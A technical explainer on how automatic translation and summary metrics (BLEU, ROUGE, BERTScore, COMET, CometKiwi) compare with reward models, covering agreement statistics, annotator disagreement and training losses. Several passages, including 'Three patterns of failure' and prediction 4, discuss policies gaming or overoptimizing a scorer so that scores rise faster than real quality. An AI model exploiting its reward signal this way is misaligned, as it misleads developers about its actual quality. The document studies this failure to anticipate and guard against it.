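# What the history of automatic text-quality metrics predicts about reward models

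## Automatic metrics, reward models and the human judgments they imitate

Automatic metrics and reward models both score text in place of a human judge. An automatic metric is a program that scores the quality of generated text, typically a machine translation or a summary. Researchers have used such programs to compare systems since 2002, when the translation metric BLEU came out, because having people judge the text is slow and expensive. A reward model is a neural network that developers fit to human preferences. They then train a language model to write text that the reward model scores more highly.

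Automatic metrics have a longer record than reward models. Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs one competition for translation systems and another for metrics, and the organisers check the metrics' scores against fresh human ratings, which researchers call meta-evaluation. Years of these checks have shown where metrics match human judgment and where they don't, so the results are a natural place to look for warnings about reward models.

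### Why generated text is hard to score

A sentence has many correct translations, and the full set is usually unknown. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, name this as the main obstacle to evaluating translations. The traditional approach is to have a person write one translation or summary, called the reference, and compare the system's output with it.

*A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020) uses a French sentence about grapefruit to show how a program that counts shared words gives a false translation a higher score than an acceptable one. The reference translation has "my most loved fruit". The false candidate changes only one word, giving "my most expensive fruit". The acceptable one shares fewer words with the reference because it has "my favorite fruit" and rewords the rest of the sentence too.

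BLEU and its counterpart for summaries, ROUGE (2004), count shared words and word sequences. Neither has parameters learned from human ratings, so the developers of learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET, which are fitted to human ratings, used them as the baseline when arguing for their own metrics. Reward models for text were introduced with a similar argument. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported that its reward model predicted human preferences better than ROUGE did, and that training against the reward model gave better summaries than training against ROUGE.

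Researchers kept using BLEU and its contemporaries after the major critiques because they had no practical alternative. Sai and colleagues plot citations of these metrics by year and find no dip after the critiques. About ten metrics were in use between 2002 and 2014, but researchers proposed at least 36 more from 2015 to 2020. Some of the newer ones score a translation against the source text alone, without a reference translation, an approach known as quality estimation (QE).

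### Two jobs for a scorer

A scorer can compare systems, as when a team runs two versions of its translator on the same test set and keeps the one with the higher average score. It can also serve as a target, with training or search changing a system's outputs to raise the score. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, calls metrics and reward models "two sides of the same coin" on these grounds. Metrics tend to specialise, though, while a reward model has to score many kinds of task, as well as things like whether a refusal was appropriate. The two research communities hardly read each other's work. Gehrmann counted citations and found that fewer than 10% crossed from one field to the other.

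The jobs make different demands. In measurement, a scorer that is too generous to one sentence and too harsh on the next may do little harm, because the errors partly cancel in the average. A system that trains against the scorer moves towards the outputs on which the scorer is too generous, and then the errors all point the same way. (Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is the usual name for this worry.)

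Three techniques use a scorer as a target.

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of outputs. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, then adjust the language model, here called the policy, so that it produces outputs with higher reward. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point, to keep the policy near the kind of text the reward model had seen.
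- Best-of-n leaves the language model's parameters alone. It samples n outputs for the same input and keeps the one the scorer rates highest.
- Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding also samples many candidates, but it uses a metric to compare each candidate with the others, as if those were references. It keeps the candidate with the highest average similarity, a sort of consensus choice.

All three jobs have variants. Direct Preference Optimization trains on human comparisons without building a separate reward model (*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026). In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) replaced the single scores of best-of-n with a round robin in which an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to compare outputs, votes on pairs of candidates. They found a clear improvement on the previous year's test data.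 Such techniques also complicate the first job. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) ranked that year's entries by metrics alone and warned that the ranking might favour systems that had used MBR decoding or picked their outputs with a QE metric.

### How people judge text

In the simplest protocol, an annotator gives one score from 0 to 100. WMT has used this protocol, called Direct Assessment, for much of the past decade. It is quick and does not require a specialist, but *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) notes its high variance, which organisers have to offset by collecting more ratings.

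In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained annotator highlights each error and gives it a category and a severity, and a formula, rather than the annotator, produces the overall score. Under the weights that Freitag and colleagues settled on, a minor error adds 1 point to the penalty, a major error adds 5, a minor punctuation error adds 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse adds 25. They chose 5 for major errors after trying weights from 1 to 10, because it gave the best balance between ranking systems stably and telling them apart. MQM has two drawbacks. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that it costs up to about ten times as much as a Direct Assessment rating, and its score depends on length. If a passage with two major errors is repeated, the penalty rises from 10 to 20, though the translation is no worse.

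Kocmi and colleagues proposed Error Span Annotation (ESA) as a compromise. Annotators mark minor and major errors without categorising them, then score the translation from 0 to 100 with their markings in view. One annotator gave 70 to a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" that used the verb for entering data. A list of vegetables that mistranslated chard as lard got 17.

In the newest version, raters see several translations of the same document side by side. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rate English–Japanese output this way and found that three translations at a time worked best, cutting the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. They also added descriptions to the scale, so that a score of 45 to 60, for instance, means the translation is usable only after substantial revision. WMT (2026)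 now uses contrastive ESA scores to evaluate the entries in its metrics competition.

Reward models mostly learn from a simpler kind of judgment, a choice between two outputs. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 such comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators who only compare outputs don't need to agree on what a score of 70 means. But a choice doesn't show how good either output is, so the preferred one may be excellent or just the better of two bad ones.

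### Measuring agreement

Three statistics recur in meta-evaluation. Suppose a metric gives outputs the scores x and people give them the scores y.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points (x, y) follow a straight line. It divides the sum of (x − mean x)(y − mean y) by the square root of [sum of (x − mean x)² times sum of (y − mean y)²]. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Because it depends on the size of the differences between scores, a few obviously terrible outputs can raise it considerably.

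Kendall's tau depends only on how the metric and people order the items. If there are no ties, tau is (C − D) / (C + D), where C is the number of pairs of items that the metric and people put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders.

Pairwise accuracy is C / (C + D), where C is the number of pairs, usually of systems, that two sets of scores rank in the same order and D is the number they rank in opposite orders. Kocmi and colleagues used it to compare ESA with an earlier MQM campaign on 13 sets of German translations, which make 78 pairs. ESA matched the earlier campaign's order on 74 pairs (94.9%), and a new round of MQM also matched it on 74.

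Any of these can apply to single outputs, each a sentence or a paragraph (segment level), or to each system's average score (system level). The two levels can give very different results. In this invented example, three systems translate four segments, and each cell gives the human score and then the metric's score.

| Segment | System A | System B | System C | Pairs the metric misorders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
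| 1 | 90 / 70 | 70 / 80 | 50 / 60 | A–B |
| 2 | 80 / 90 | 85 / 70 | 60 / 75 | A–B, B–C |
| 3 | 95 / 80 | 60 / 75 | 70 / 45 | B–C |
| 4 | 75 / 80 | 65 / 55 | 40 / 60 | B–C |
| Average | 85 / 80 | 70 / 70 | 55 / 60 | none |

At system level, the metric orders all three pairs correctly, so Pearson correlation and tau are both 1. Within segments, it misorders 5 of 12 pairs, for a tau of 0.17. The metric would therefore identify the best system, but someone using it to pick the best of three candidates for each sentence would choose wrongly for two of the four sentences.

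Real metrics show the same gap. Freitag and colleagues re-scored English–German output from the 2020 competition with MQM and found that the competing metrics averaged a tau of 0.637 at system level and 0.228 at segment level. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.228 means that the metrics ordered about 61 in 100 pairs correctly, compared with 50 by chance. Best-of-n and RLHF both work on single outputs, so the segment-level figure is more relevant to training.

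### Who the annotators are, and how much they disagree

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings by professional translators for Estonian and Korean, linguists and students at Charles University for Czech, and a paid online crowd for Egyptian Arabic and Maasai, among others. All annotators for a language pair also rated one common set of segments. The agreement column below gives the Pearson correlation between annotators on that set. The last column gives the average human scores of the worst and best entries, counting human translations as entries.

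| Language pair | Annotators | Agreement | Worst and best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| English→Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 | 0.9, 78.5 |
| English→Bhojpuri | 4 | 0.85 | 1.7, 94.9 |
| English→Icelandic | 5 | 0.69 | 10.5, 87.5 |
| English→Ukrainian | 2 | 0.64 | 79.8, 90.3 |
| English→Japanese | 40 | 0.28 | 67.8, 89.2 |
| English→Chinese | 39 | 0.23 | 70.5, 88.4 |
| English→Maasai | 4 | 0.17 | 0.5, 9.8 |

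The correlations depend partly on how much the entries vary in quality, so they should not be read as a ranking of how careful the annotators were. Annotators agree easily when some entries are useless and others are good. When all the entries are decent (Chinese) or nearly all are unusable (Maasai), the scores differ mostly because of the annotators' taste and severity, and the correlation falls. Ukrainian does not fit this pattern, and the annotator pools also differ in size, so variation in quality is probably only part of the explanation.

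In the main trial of contrastive ESA, two professionals rating the same Japanese translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average, depending on how many translations were on screen. With three on screen, the average difference was 17 points, while the best and worst of the ten systems were less than 19 points apart. Ranking the systems therefore requires averaging over many segments.

Who does the rating can matter more than the protocol. When Kocmi and colleagues reran MQM on German for their ESA study, their annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment, compared with 3.37 for the original WMT annotators. Freitag and colleagues found a more worrying difference, a bias shared by less expert raters. Their ten English–German "systems" included a human translation that linguists had paraphrased as much as they could. WMT's own raters had ranked it last, but professional translators using MQM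 ranked it third, ahead of every machine. Freitag and colleagues attribute the low ranking to less expert raters' preference for literal, easy-to-check translations. A metric fitted to such ratings would presumably reproduce that preference.

Preference data have the same problems. Stiennon and colleagues trained their hired labelers and monitored them closely. The labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. In an earlier project with less supervision, the labelers rated the resulting summaries highly but the researchers did not. Individuals are not fully consistent either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. That figure is rough because it comes from only 75 comparisons, but the pattern within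 it is plausible. Participants preferred the same answer 74% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

Little of this disagreement reaches the reward model. Developers usually train it to predict the majority label and drop or downweight contested items, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), so its single score doesn't show whether people were unanimous or split. Outsiders can seldom check who those people were. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis by Chalkidis which found that, after 2022, reports on major models virtually stopped describing annotators' backgrounds or training. WMT publishes both, which makes it far easier to audit on this point.

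### Three patterns of failure

The history of metrics contains three recurring failures, and it is an open question for each whether reward models share it.

The simplest problem is weak agreement, where the scorer tracks human judgment only loosely, especially on single outputs, even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Some of the disagreement comes from the human ratings themselves, and separating that from the scorer's own errors is harder than it looks from most correlation tables.

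Gaming under tuning occurs when a system is trained to raise the score or searches for outputs that score highly. The score rises, but human-judged quality rises less, stalls or falls. Reward-model researchers call the later stages overoptimization. A scorer's correlation with human judgments on ordinary outputs is a poor guide to how severe the gaming will become, because tuning tends to produce kinds of outputs that the sample did not include.

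Scorers drift from human judgment as systems improve. A scorer that could separate bad translations from passable ones may be of little use for separating good from very good. Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the English–German systems they were comparing. Their professional raters placed these clearly above all the machine translations, but the metrics' average system-level tau dropped from 0.637 to 0.123.

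Drift takes years to affect a metric, as one generation of systems replaces another, but it can affect a reward model within a single training run, because training keeps moving the policy toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. Stiennon and colleagues designed their procedure to allow for this. It includes a KL penalty and lets developers collect new human comparisons on the trained policy's outputs and retrain the reward model.

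## How the scores are computed, from BLEU to COMET to a reward model

The more closely a metric's design resembles a reward model's, the more its record, including its failures, should help predict how reward models behave. Early metrics count words, later ones use a language model, and learned metrics are built much like reward models.

### Counting shared words: BLEU and ROUGE

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) designed BLEU as an inexpensive score that developers could use to check the effect of daily changes to a translation system. They assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. BLEU needs no training data, only reference translations, and it measures closeness by counting shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words.

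For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. An n-gram earns credit only as many times as it occurs in any one reference. Without that cap, the candidate "the the the the the the the" would have perfect single-word precision against "The cat is on the mat". With the cap, its precision is 2/7. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

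BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty (BP) is 1 when the candidate's word count, c, is at least the reference's word count, r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. BLEU includes this penalty because a very short fragment such as "of the" can have perfect precision.

Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat". One candidate drops an article and the other puts the cat on a hat.

| | "the cat sat on mat" | "the cat sat on the hat" |
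|---|---|---|
| p₁ (single words) | 5/5 | 5/6 |
| p₂ (pairs) | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| p₃ (triples) | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| p₄ (runs of four) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Brevity penalty | e^(1 − 6/5) = 0.82 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The candidate with the wrong meaning scores higher, and would even without the brevity penalty. Each candidate has one unmatched pair, one unmatched triple and one unmatched run of four, but the shorter candidate has fewer n-grams, so each miss lowers its precision more. The formula gives "mat" and "the" equal weight. A fair paraphrase, "A cat was sitting on the mat", scores even lower. It shares no run of four words with the reference, so p₄ is 0, which makes the whole score 0.

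Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU could misjudge single sentences like this. BLEU adds up n-gram counts over the whole test set before dividing, and they asked only that it match human judgment on average over that set. They expected the errors to cancel out when comparing systems if the references came from several translators with different styles. They also wanted BLEU to distinguish between two human translations of different quality, so that it would stay valid as machines approached human level. BLEU did distinguish them in their own test, but that test included only two human translators, one of whom was not a native speaker of either language.

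Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, brought the same idea to summaries. Judging summaries by hand on the scale of the field's yearly competition, the Document Understanding Conference, would have taken more than 3,000 hours. ROUGE-N turns the precision around into recall:

ROUGE-N = (reference n-grams that the candidate matches) / (all n-grams in the reference)

Recall suited the purpose because the competition's judges scored how much of a human summary's content the machine summary covered. However, recall can't fall when a summary gets longer, so length has to be controlled separately, as the competition did by setting target lengths.

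Another variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference, while ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.5. ROUGE-L doesn't help with the cat example. In the recall form that the competition used, it gives both candidates 5/6, while ROUGE-2 gives 0.8 to the candidate with "hat" and 0.6 to the other.

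### Borrowing a language model: BERTScore and BARTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to give paraphrases proper credit. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. It runs both sentences through BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, which turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Each token is then paired with its closest counterpart in the other sentence:

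R = average, over reference tokens, of the highest similarity to any candidate token

P = average, over candidate tokens, of the highest similarity to any reference token

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Zhang and colleagues did not fit BERTScore to human ratings, although they used ratings from 2016 to choose which layer of the network to take the vectors from. Soft matching can also penalize wrong words too little. BLEU gave "hat" no credit, but BERTScore gives it partial credit for resembling the nearest reference word. Whether the penalty is large enough therefore depends on how far apart the language model places the two words' vectors.

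Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, made fuller use of a language model by treating its probabilities as the score. Their model, BART, was trained to restore damaged text and can estimate how likely one text is given another. For a text y with tokens y₁ to yₘ and a given text x,

BARTScore = Σₜ wₜ × log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

with the same weight w for every token. The choice of x and y determines what the score measures. The probability of a summary given its source document is meant to capture faithfulness, and the probability of the reference given the summary captures coverage. Yuan and colleagues wanted one tool for several aspects of quality, with no human ratings to collect. They also found that adding the phrase "such as" to the translated text improved agreement with people on German–English by up to three percentage points. That was a convenient trick, but it also suggests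 that the score depends on phrasing that has little to do with quality.

### Fitting a metric to human ratings: BLEURT and COMET

*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) puts a single linear layer on top of BERT. BERT encodes the reference and the candidate together as a vector v, and the linear layer computes the predicted rating ŷ = Wv + b. Training adjusts W, b and BERT's weights to minimise the average of (y − ŷ)², where y is the human rating.

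Sellam and colleagues worried about having too few human ratings and about having ratings of the wrong systems. Translation systems improve, so a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to tell the best systems of 2019 apart. They called this "quality drift". In response, they added a stage of training on artificial data before the metric was trained on human ratings.

BLEURT first trained on about 6.5 million damaged or reworded versions of 1.8 million Wikipedia segments. These were made by blanking out words and letting BERT refill them, by translating into another language and back, and by deleting words at random. The deletions were meant to prepare BLEURT for pathological outputs, such as empty or truncated sentences. For each pair of original and altered text, BLEURT learned to predict nine signals that programs could compute without human ratings. Three were the scores from BLEU,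 ROUGE and BERTScore. Four were probabilities that one sentence was a round-trip translation of the other. The last two were whether one sentence entailed or contradicted the other and whether the altered version came from round-trip translation. BLEURT then trained on human ratings, of which WMT supplied between about 5,000 and 148,000 depending on the year. BLEURT therefore learned to predict BLEU scores before it saw any human ratings, though the later training could overwrite what it had learned.

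COMET uses the source text too. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, built it because existing metrics agreed poorly with people on single segments and struggled to separate the best systems. A pretrained multilingual network, XLM-RoBERTa, turns the source, the candidate translation and the reference into vectors s, h and r. COMET combines them into one long vector,

[h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

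where ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. A small feed-forward network converts this into one number, and training again minimises the squared error against a human score. Rei and colleagues trained one version on 173,000 translations labelled with the amount of editing that a person needed to correct them. Another learned from only 12,000 customer-support messages with MQM scores.

They also built a version that learns from comparisons. Each training example has a better translation h⁺ and a worse one h⁻, and the loss is

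L = max(0, d(s, h⁺) − d(s, h⁻) + ε) + max(0, d(r, h⁺) − d(r, h⁻) + ε)

where d is the distance between two vectors. The loss reaches zero once the better translation is closer than the worse one to both the source and the reference, by a margin of at least ε. The comparisons came from WMT's ratings on the 100-point scale, which the organisers turned into "better" and "worse" only when two translations were more than 25 points apart.

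This ranking version of COMET is the closest thing in the metrics literature to an early reward model. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) reports that it did well on single segments but worse than the rating-based versions at system level. Rei and colleagues suspected that the 25-point rule was the cause. A scorer trained only on clear-cut pairs may learn to spot clear differences without learning where a translation belongs on a scale. The comparison isn't clean, because the ranking version also used a smaller pretrained network after training with the larger one proved unstable. However, the smaller network didn't stop it from doing well on segments.

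The same WMT entry included a version of COMET that the team made by removing the reference from the input. *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea into a dedicated QE metric. CometKiwi reads the source and the translation as one sequence, so the network can compare their words directly, and a two-layer network turns the result into a score. It trained first on 657,000 human ratings covering 24 language pairs, with references mixed in as extra training material, and then on further ratings without references. The loss is ½(y − ŷ)², and some versions add a second loss for labelling each translated word as OK or BAD. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) introduced larger models that agreed more closely with human ratings.

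### Fitting a reward model to human choices

An ordinary reward model starts as a pretrained language model. Developers add a linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt x and a response y into one number, the reward r(x, y). They then train the model on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt.

The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for turning paired comparisons into scores. As Feng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *MT-RewardTree*, set it out, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

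P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If people did prefer A, the loss for that pair is −log σ(r_A − r_B). When A's reward is higher by 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. A lead of 3 gives 0.95 and 0.05. If the reward model has the pair the wrong way round by 1, the loss is 1.31.

The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt, and subtracting 5 for another prompt, wouldn't change the loss. A reward of 2 therefore doesn't have to indicate a good answer, or the same quality as a reward of 2 on another prompt.

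Developers built these models to be training targets from the start. Feng and colleagues give the standard objective, in which the policy π is trained to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π_ref is the language model before this training. The average of the log ratio is the KL divergence, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Newer training methods make the reliance on differences even stronger. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, describe Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for one prompt and converts each reward rᵢ into an advantage:

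Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose four translations score 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93, and four others score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Both groups get the same advantages, −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the small gaps in the first group are just noise in the scorer, the policy learns from that noise as strongly as it learns from the large gaps in the second group.

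Direct Preference Optimization skips the separate reward model, but its mathematics still defines a reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for a response to the original model's. This is similar to BARTScore, which also treats log probability as a sign of quality. Gehrmann observes that the literature on reward models does not connect this reward to the older use of model probabilities in evaluation. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares such implicit reward models with ones that have a linear layer, using the same data, loss and language model. The implicit ones rely more on superficial cues in the choice of tokens and often perform worse when the wording changes. BARTScore's response to "such as" looks like a mild case of the same problem, though none of these papers compares the two directly.

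### LLM judges and rubrics

An LLM judge needs no fitting, only a prompt with the text and some instructions. Developers call a model trained to do this job for reinforcement learning a generative reward model, and it usually writes out some reasoning before the score. Yang and colleagues found that judges scoring one translation at a time often gave top marks to several translations of clearly different quality. A group of identical scores gives GRPO no training signal, so their model compares the whole group in writing, ranks the translations and then assigns scores that follow the ranking.

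Rubric scoring breaks the judgment into explicit criteria, such as whether a medical answer tells the patient when to seek help, and combines the results. This brings reward modelling closer to traditional metrics, which mostly measure one defined aspect of quality. According to Gehrmann, Google named rubric-based scoring as an important part of training Gemini 2.5. Gehrmann also cites two studies in which giving a judge more detailed instructions had little effect on its performance. If that holds generally, a judge's scores depend on standards already built into the model, and it may not apply a criterion written into the prompt.

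### COMET and a reward model side by side

| | COMET | CometKiwi | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Pretrained multilingual encoder | Pretrained multilingual encoder | Pretrained language model |
| Reads | Source, translation, reference | Source, translation | Prompt, response |
| Produces the score with | Small feed-forward network | Small feed-forward network | Linear layer |
| Learns from | Human ratings, or better/worse pairs | Human ratings | Better/worse pairs |
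| Loss | Squared error, or a margin loss on pairs | Squared error | Bradley–Terry |
| First purpose | Measuring translation quality | Estimating quality without a reference | Training a policy |

A version of COMET that uses no reference and is trained on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss is a reward model for translation. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues class both the largest CometKiwi and their own Bradley–Terry model as discriminative reward models, meaning ones that output a score directly without writing any reasoning. In 2021, Yuan and colleagues sorted metrics into those that match texts, predict ratings, learn rankings or use generation probabilities. An ordinary reward model would fit in their ranking class.

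Metrics can also supply the training data for reward models. To train reward models for translation, Feng and colleagues used CometKiwi's scores instead of human judgments to decide which of two continuations was better. They kept a pair only if its scores differed by between 0.04 and 0.4. A reward model trained this way would learn any systematic error in CometKiwi as if it were a human preference.

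### Gehrmann's argument, and where it stops

In October 2025 Gehrmann argued for treating metrics and reward models as one kind of object because their builders face the same decisions about inputs, outputs and annotators. The history supports this. Researchers used BLEU-like scores as rewards for reinforcement learning well before RLHF was applied to text, and BLEURT was submitted to WMT and then used as a reward within about a year of its release. Reward models then came from separate work on games and robotics, and the researchers who built them developed their own benchmarks and vocabulary.

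Gehrmann's figure of under 10% for citations between the two fields is based on up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, with roughly 10,000 citations per field per year. Gehrmann counted a citation as going to the metrics literature if the cited paper's title or abstract contained "metric" or "metrics", and to the reward-model literature if it contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy". Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to their own field, compared with 15–20% for metrics papers.

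Gehrmann warns against reading much into the exact numbers, and the method probably misses some links between the two literatures. The titles and abstracts of the BLEU, ROUGE and CometKiwi papers don't contain the word "metric", so a reward-model paper could cite all three without being counted as citing metrics research. Other papers mention metrics only in passing, which pushes the count the other way. Publication venues are better evidence because they don't depend on those keywords. Reward-model papers mostly cite machine-learning conferences, while metrics papers spread their citations evenly across fields. The separation therefore seems real, even if "under 10%" is a rough figure.

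Gehrmann wants the fields to share methods, such as ways of collecting preferences and testing scorers, but not to merge. One reason is Goodhart's law. A scorer used as the training target can't also be the independent check on the result, so neither tool can replace the other. Another is that a merged field might settle on a few benchmarks, which would then become targets themselves. Reward models also encode the policies of the organisation that trains them, for example on which requests to refuse. Two good reward models may therefore disagree, which makes a single public ranking hard to interpret. On mathematics problems with a known answer, a program can largely check the answer, so there is less need for a learned scorer.

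### Differences that could block a prediction

Most of the evidence on automatic metrics comes from those that compare a text with a human-written reference, which limits how far the text can stray from the human version and still score well. Reward models normally have no reference. Quality estimation (QE) metrics such as CometKiwi don't either, so CometKiwi's record is a better guide to reward models than BLEU's. Gehrmann notes that metrics without references have improved a lot but still do worse than those with them.

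The range of tasks a reward model has to score is a bigger obstacle. A translation's source text fixes what it should contain, whereas a request for advice or a short story leaves much of the content open. Metrics have generally worked poorly when moved to new tasks. Sai and colleagues describe how researchers adopted BLEU for question generation and goal-oriented dialogue, although it can't measure whether a question has an answer in the passage or whether the dialogue met the user's goal. Reward models are at least trained on many tasks, but it is hard to know in advance whether that makes them robust or gives them more ways to fail.

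COMET's rating-based versions are trained to predict where a translation falls on a human scale, so their scores can be meaningfully averaged over a test set. An ordinary reward model is trained only to predict which response to the same prompt is better. That is enough for best-of-n or GRPO, because both compare outputs for one prompt. But with the objective that Feng and colleagues describe, an arbitrary offset between prompts can add noise to training, even though it doesn't change which response is best for each prompt. Gehrmann complains that benchmarks for reward models usually report how often the model picks the best response and ignore whether its scores are well calibrated.

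The hardest difference to assess is how much optimization each scorer was designed to withstand. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for developers checking daily changes, which is a mild form of selection. Its cap on repeated words and its brevity penalty guard against a careless system's mistakes, but not necessarily against an optimizer searching for high scores. Sellam and colleagues designed BLEURT to handle broken outputs and better systems, also without planning for an optimizer. Reward-model developers expected optimization pressure, so they added a KL penalty, and Stiennon and colleagues also collected rounds of new human comparisons. If reward models withstand more optimization than metrics did, these precautions outside the scorer may be the reason, since the networks themselves are so similar.

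### What the designs predict

The designs alone suggest seven predictions. They are not equally safe.

1. Reward models should not repeat BLEU's low scores for good paraphrases. They have no reference to match, so this well-known complaint about metrics should mostly disappear. (Implicit reward models are a possible exception, given their sensitivity to wording.)

2. They should be less reliable on single outputs than on averages over many outputs. Learned metrics and reward models both fit noisy human judgments and compress a whole text into one number, so single scores will carry errors that averaging would reduce.

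3. Small changes that ruin the meaning should remain a weak spot, though a less severe one than for BLEU. A neural scorer can learn that "hat" matters more than "the". But two sampled responses usually differ in many ways at once, so preference data rarely isolate one wrong number, name or negation. Long responses should be worst, because one wrong word is a smaller part of what the scorer reads. A large reward model that caught such errors about as well as careful people do would count against this prediction.

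4. Optimizing against a reward model should eventually push the score up faster than quality. The direction is a fairly safe bet, since the metrics most like reward models offer no special protection. The design says little about how soon it happens. The form should differ from the gaming of BLEU: with no reference to match, the likely exploits are fluent texts with features that people tend to prefer, such as length or a confident tone, and less often strings of matching words.

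5. Reward models should get worse at telling outputs apart as the policy improves. They learn from the outputs of earlier policies, which is just what worried Sellam and colleagues about ratings from 2015. The ranking version of COMET adds a further reason for concern if developers train mostly on clear-cut pairs, because a better policy produces more close calls. Fresh comparisons should help, and so might a stronger base model.

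6. Reward scores should be hard to compare across prompts. This one comes from the Bradley–Terry loss and has little precedent among metrics that predict ratings, so the history of BLEU or COMET would not have warned anyone about it.

7. Scorers with a common origin should make some of the same mistakes. If a reward model learned from CometKiwi's labels, a high CometKiwi score for the trained policy is weak evidence of quality. The same goes, less strongly, for scorers that merely share a pretrained network or a pool of annotators.

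## Correlation studies of metrics against human judges

Researchers have checked metrics against human judges since BLEU came out, and plenty of evidence now mostly supports one of the predictions above, that scorers do better on averages than on single outputs. How closely metrics and people agree is far less settled. Estimates have varied with the systems studied, the people judging them and the formula used to measure agreement, and changing any of these has sometimes reversed the conclusion.

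### BLEU's record from 2002 to 2018

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on five sets of Chinese–English translations, three by commercial programs and two by human translators. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers, none of them professional translators, rated translations of 50 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5. BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the English speakers' average ratings and 0.96 with the Chinese speakers'.

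Five systems is a very small sample, and these fell into two groups. BLEU scores were 0.05 to 0.09 for the three programs and 0.19 and 0.26 for the two human translators, so almost any metric that separated people from machines would have had a high correlation. BLEU also ranked the three programs in the same order as the judges did, which is more impressive. The judges disagreed about the two human translators. The English speakers, who rated only readability and fluency, clearly preferred the native speaker's translations, which BLEU also scored higher. The Chinese speakers saw no significant difference.

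BLEU's first prominent failures involved systems that worked differently from the rest. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, examined a 2005 Arabic–English evaluation by the US standards agency NIST. Judges ranked one of the seven entries first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. Only that entry had human help: English speakers chose among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. BLEU scores explained 14% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning the translations preserved (R² = 0.14) across all seven entries, and 87% when that entry was excluded.

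Callison-Burch and colleagues then compared Systran, a translator built from hand-written rules, with two statistical systems on French–English. They trained one of the statistical systems on only 1/64 of the data, which left its BLEU score just above Systran's. Three judges scored 300 sentences from each system and rated Systran much higher than its BLEU score implied.

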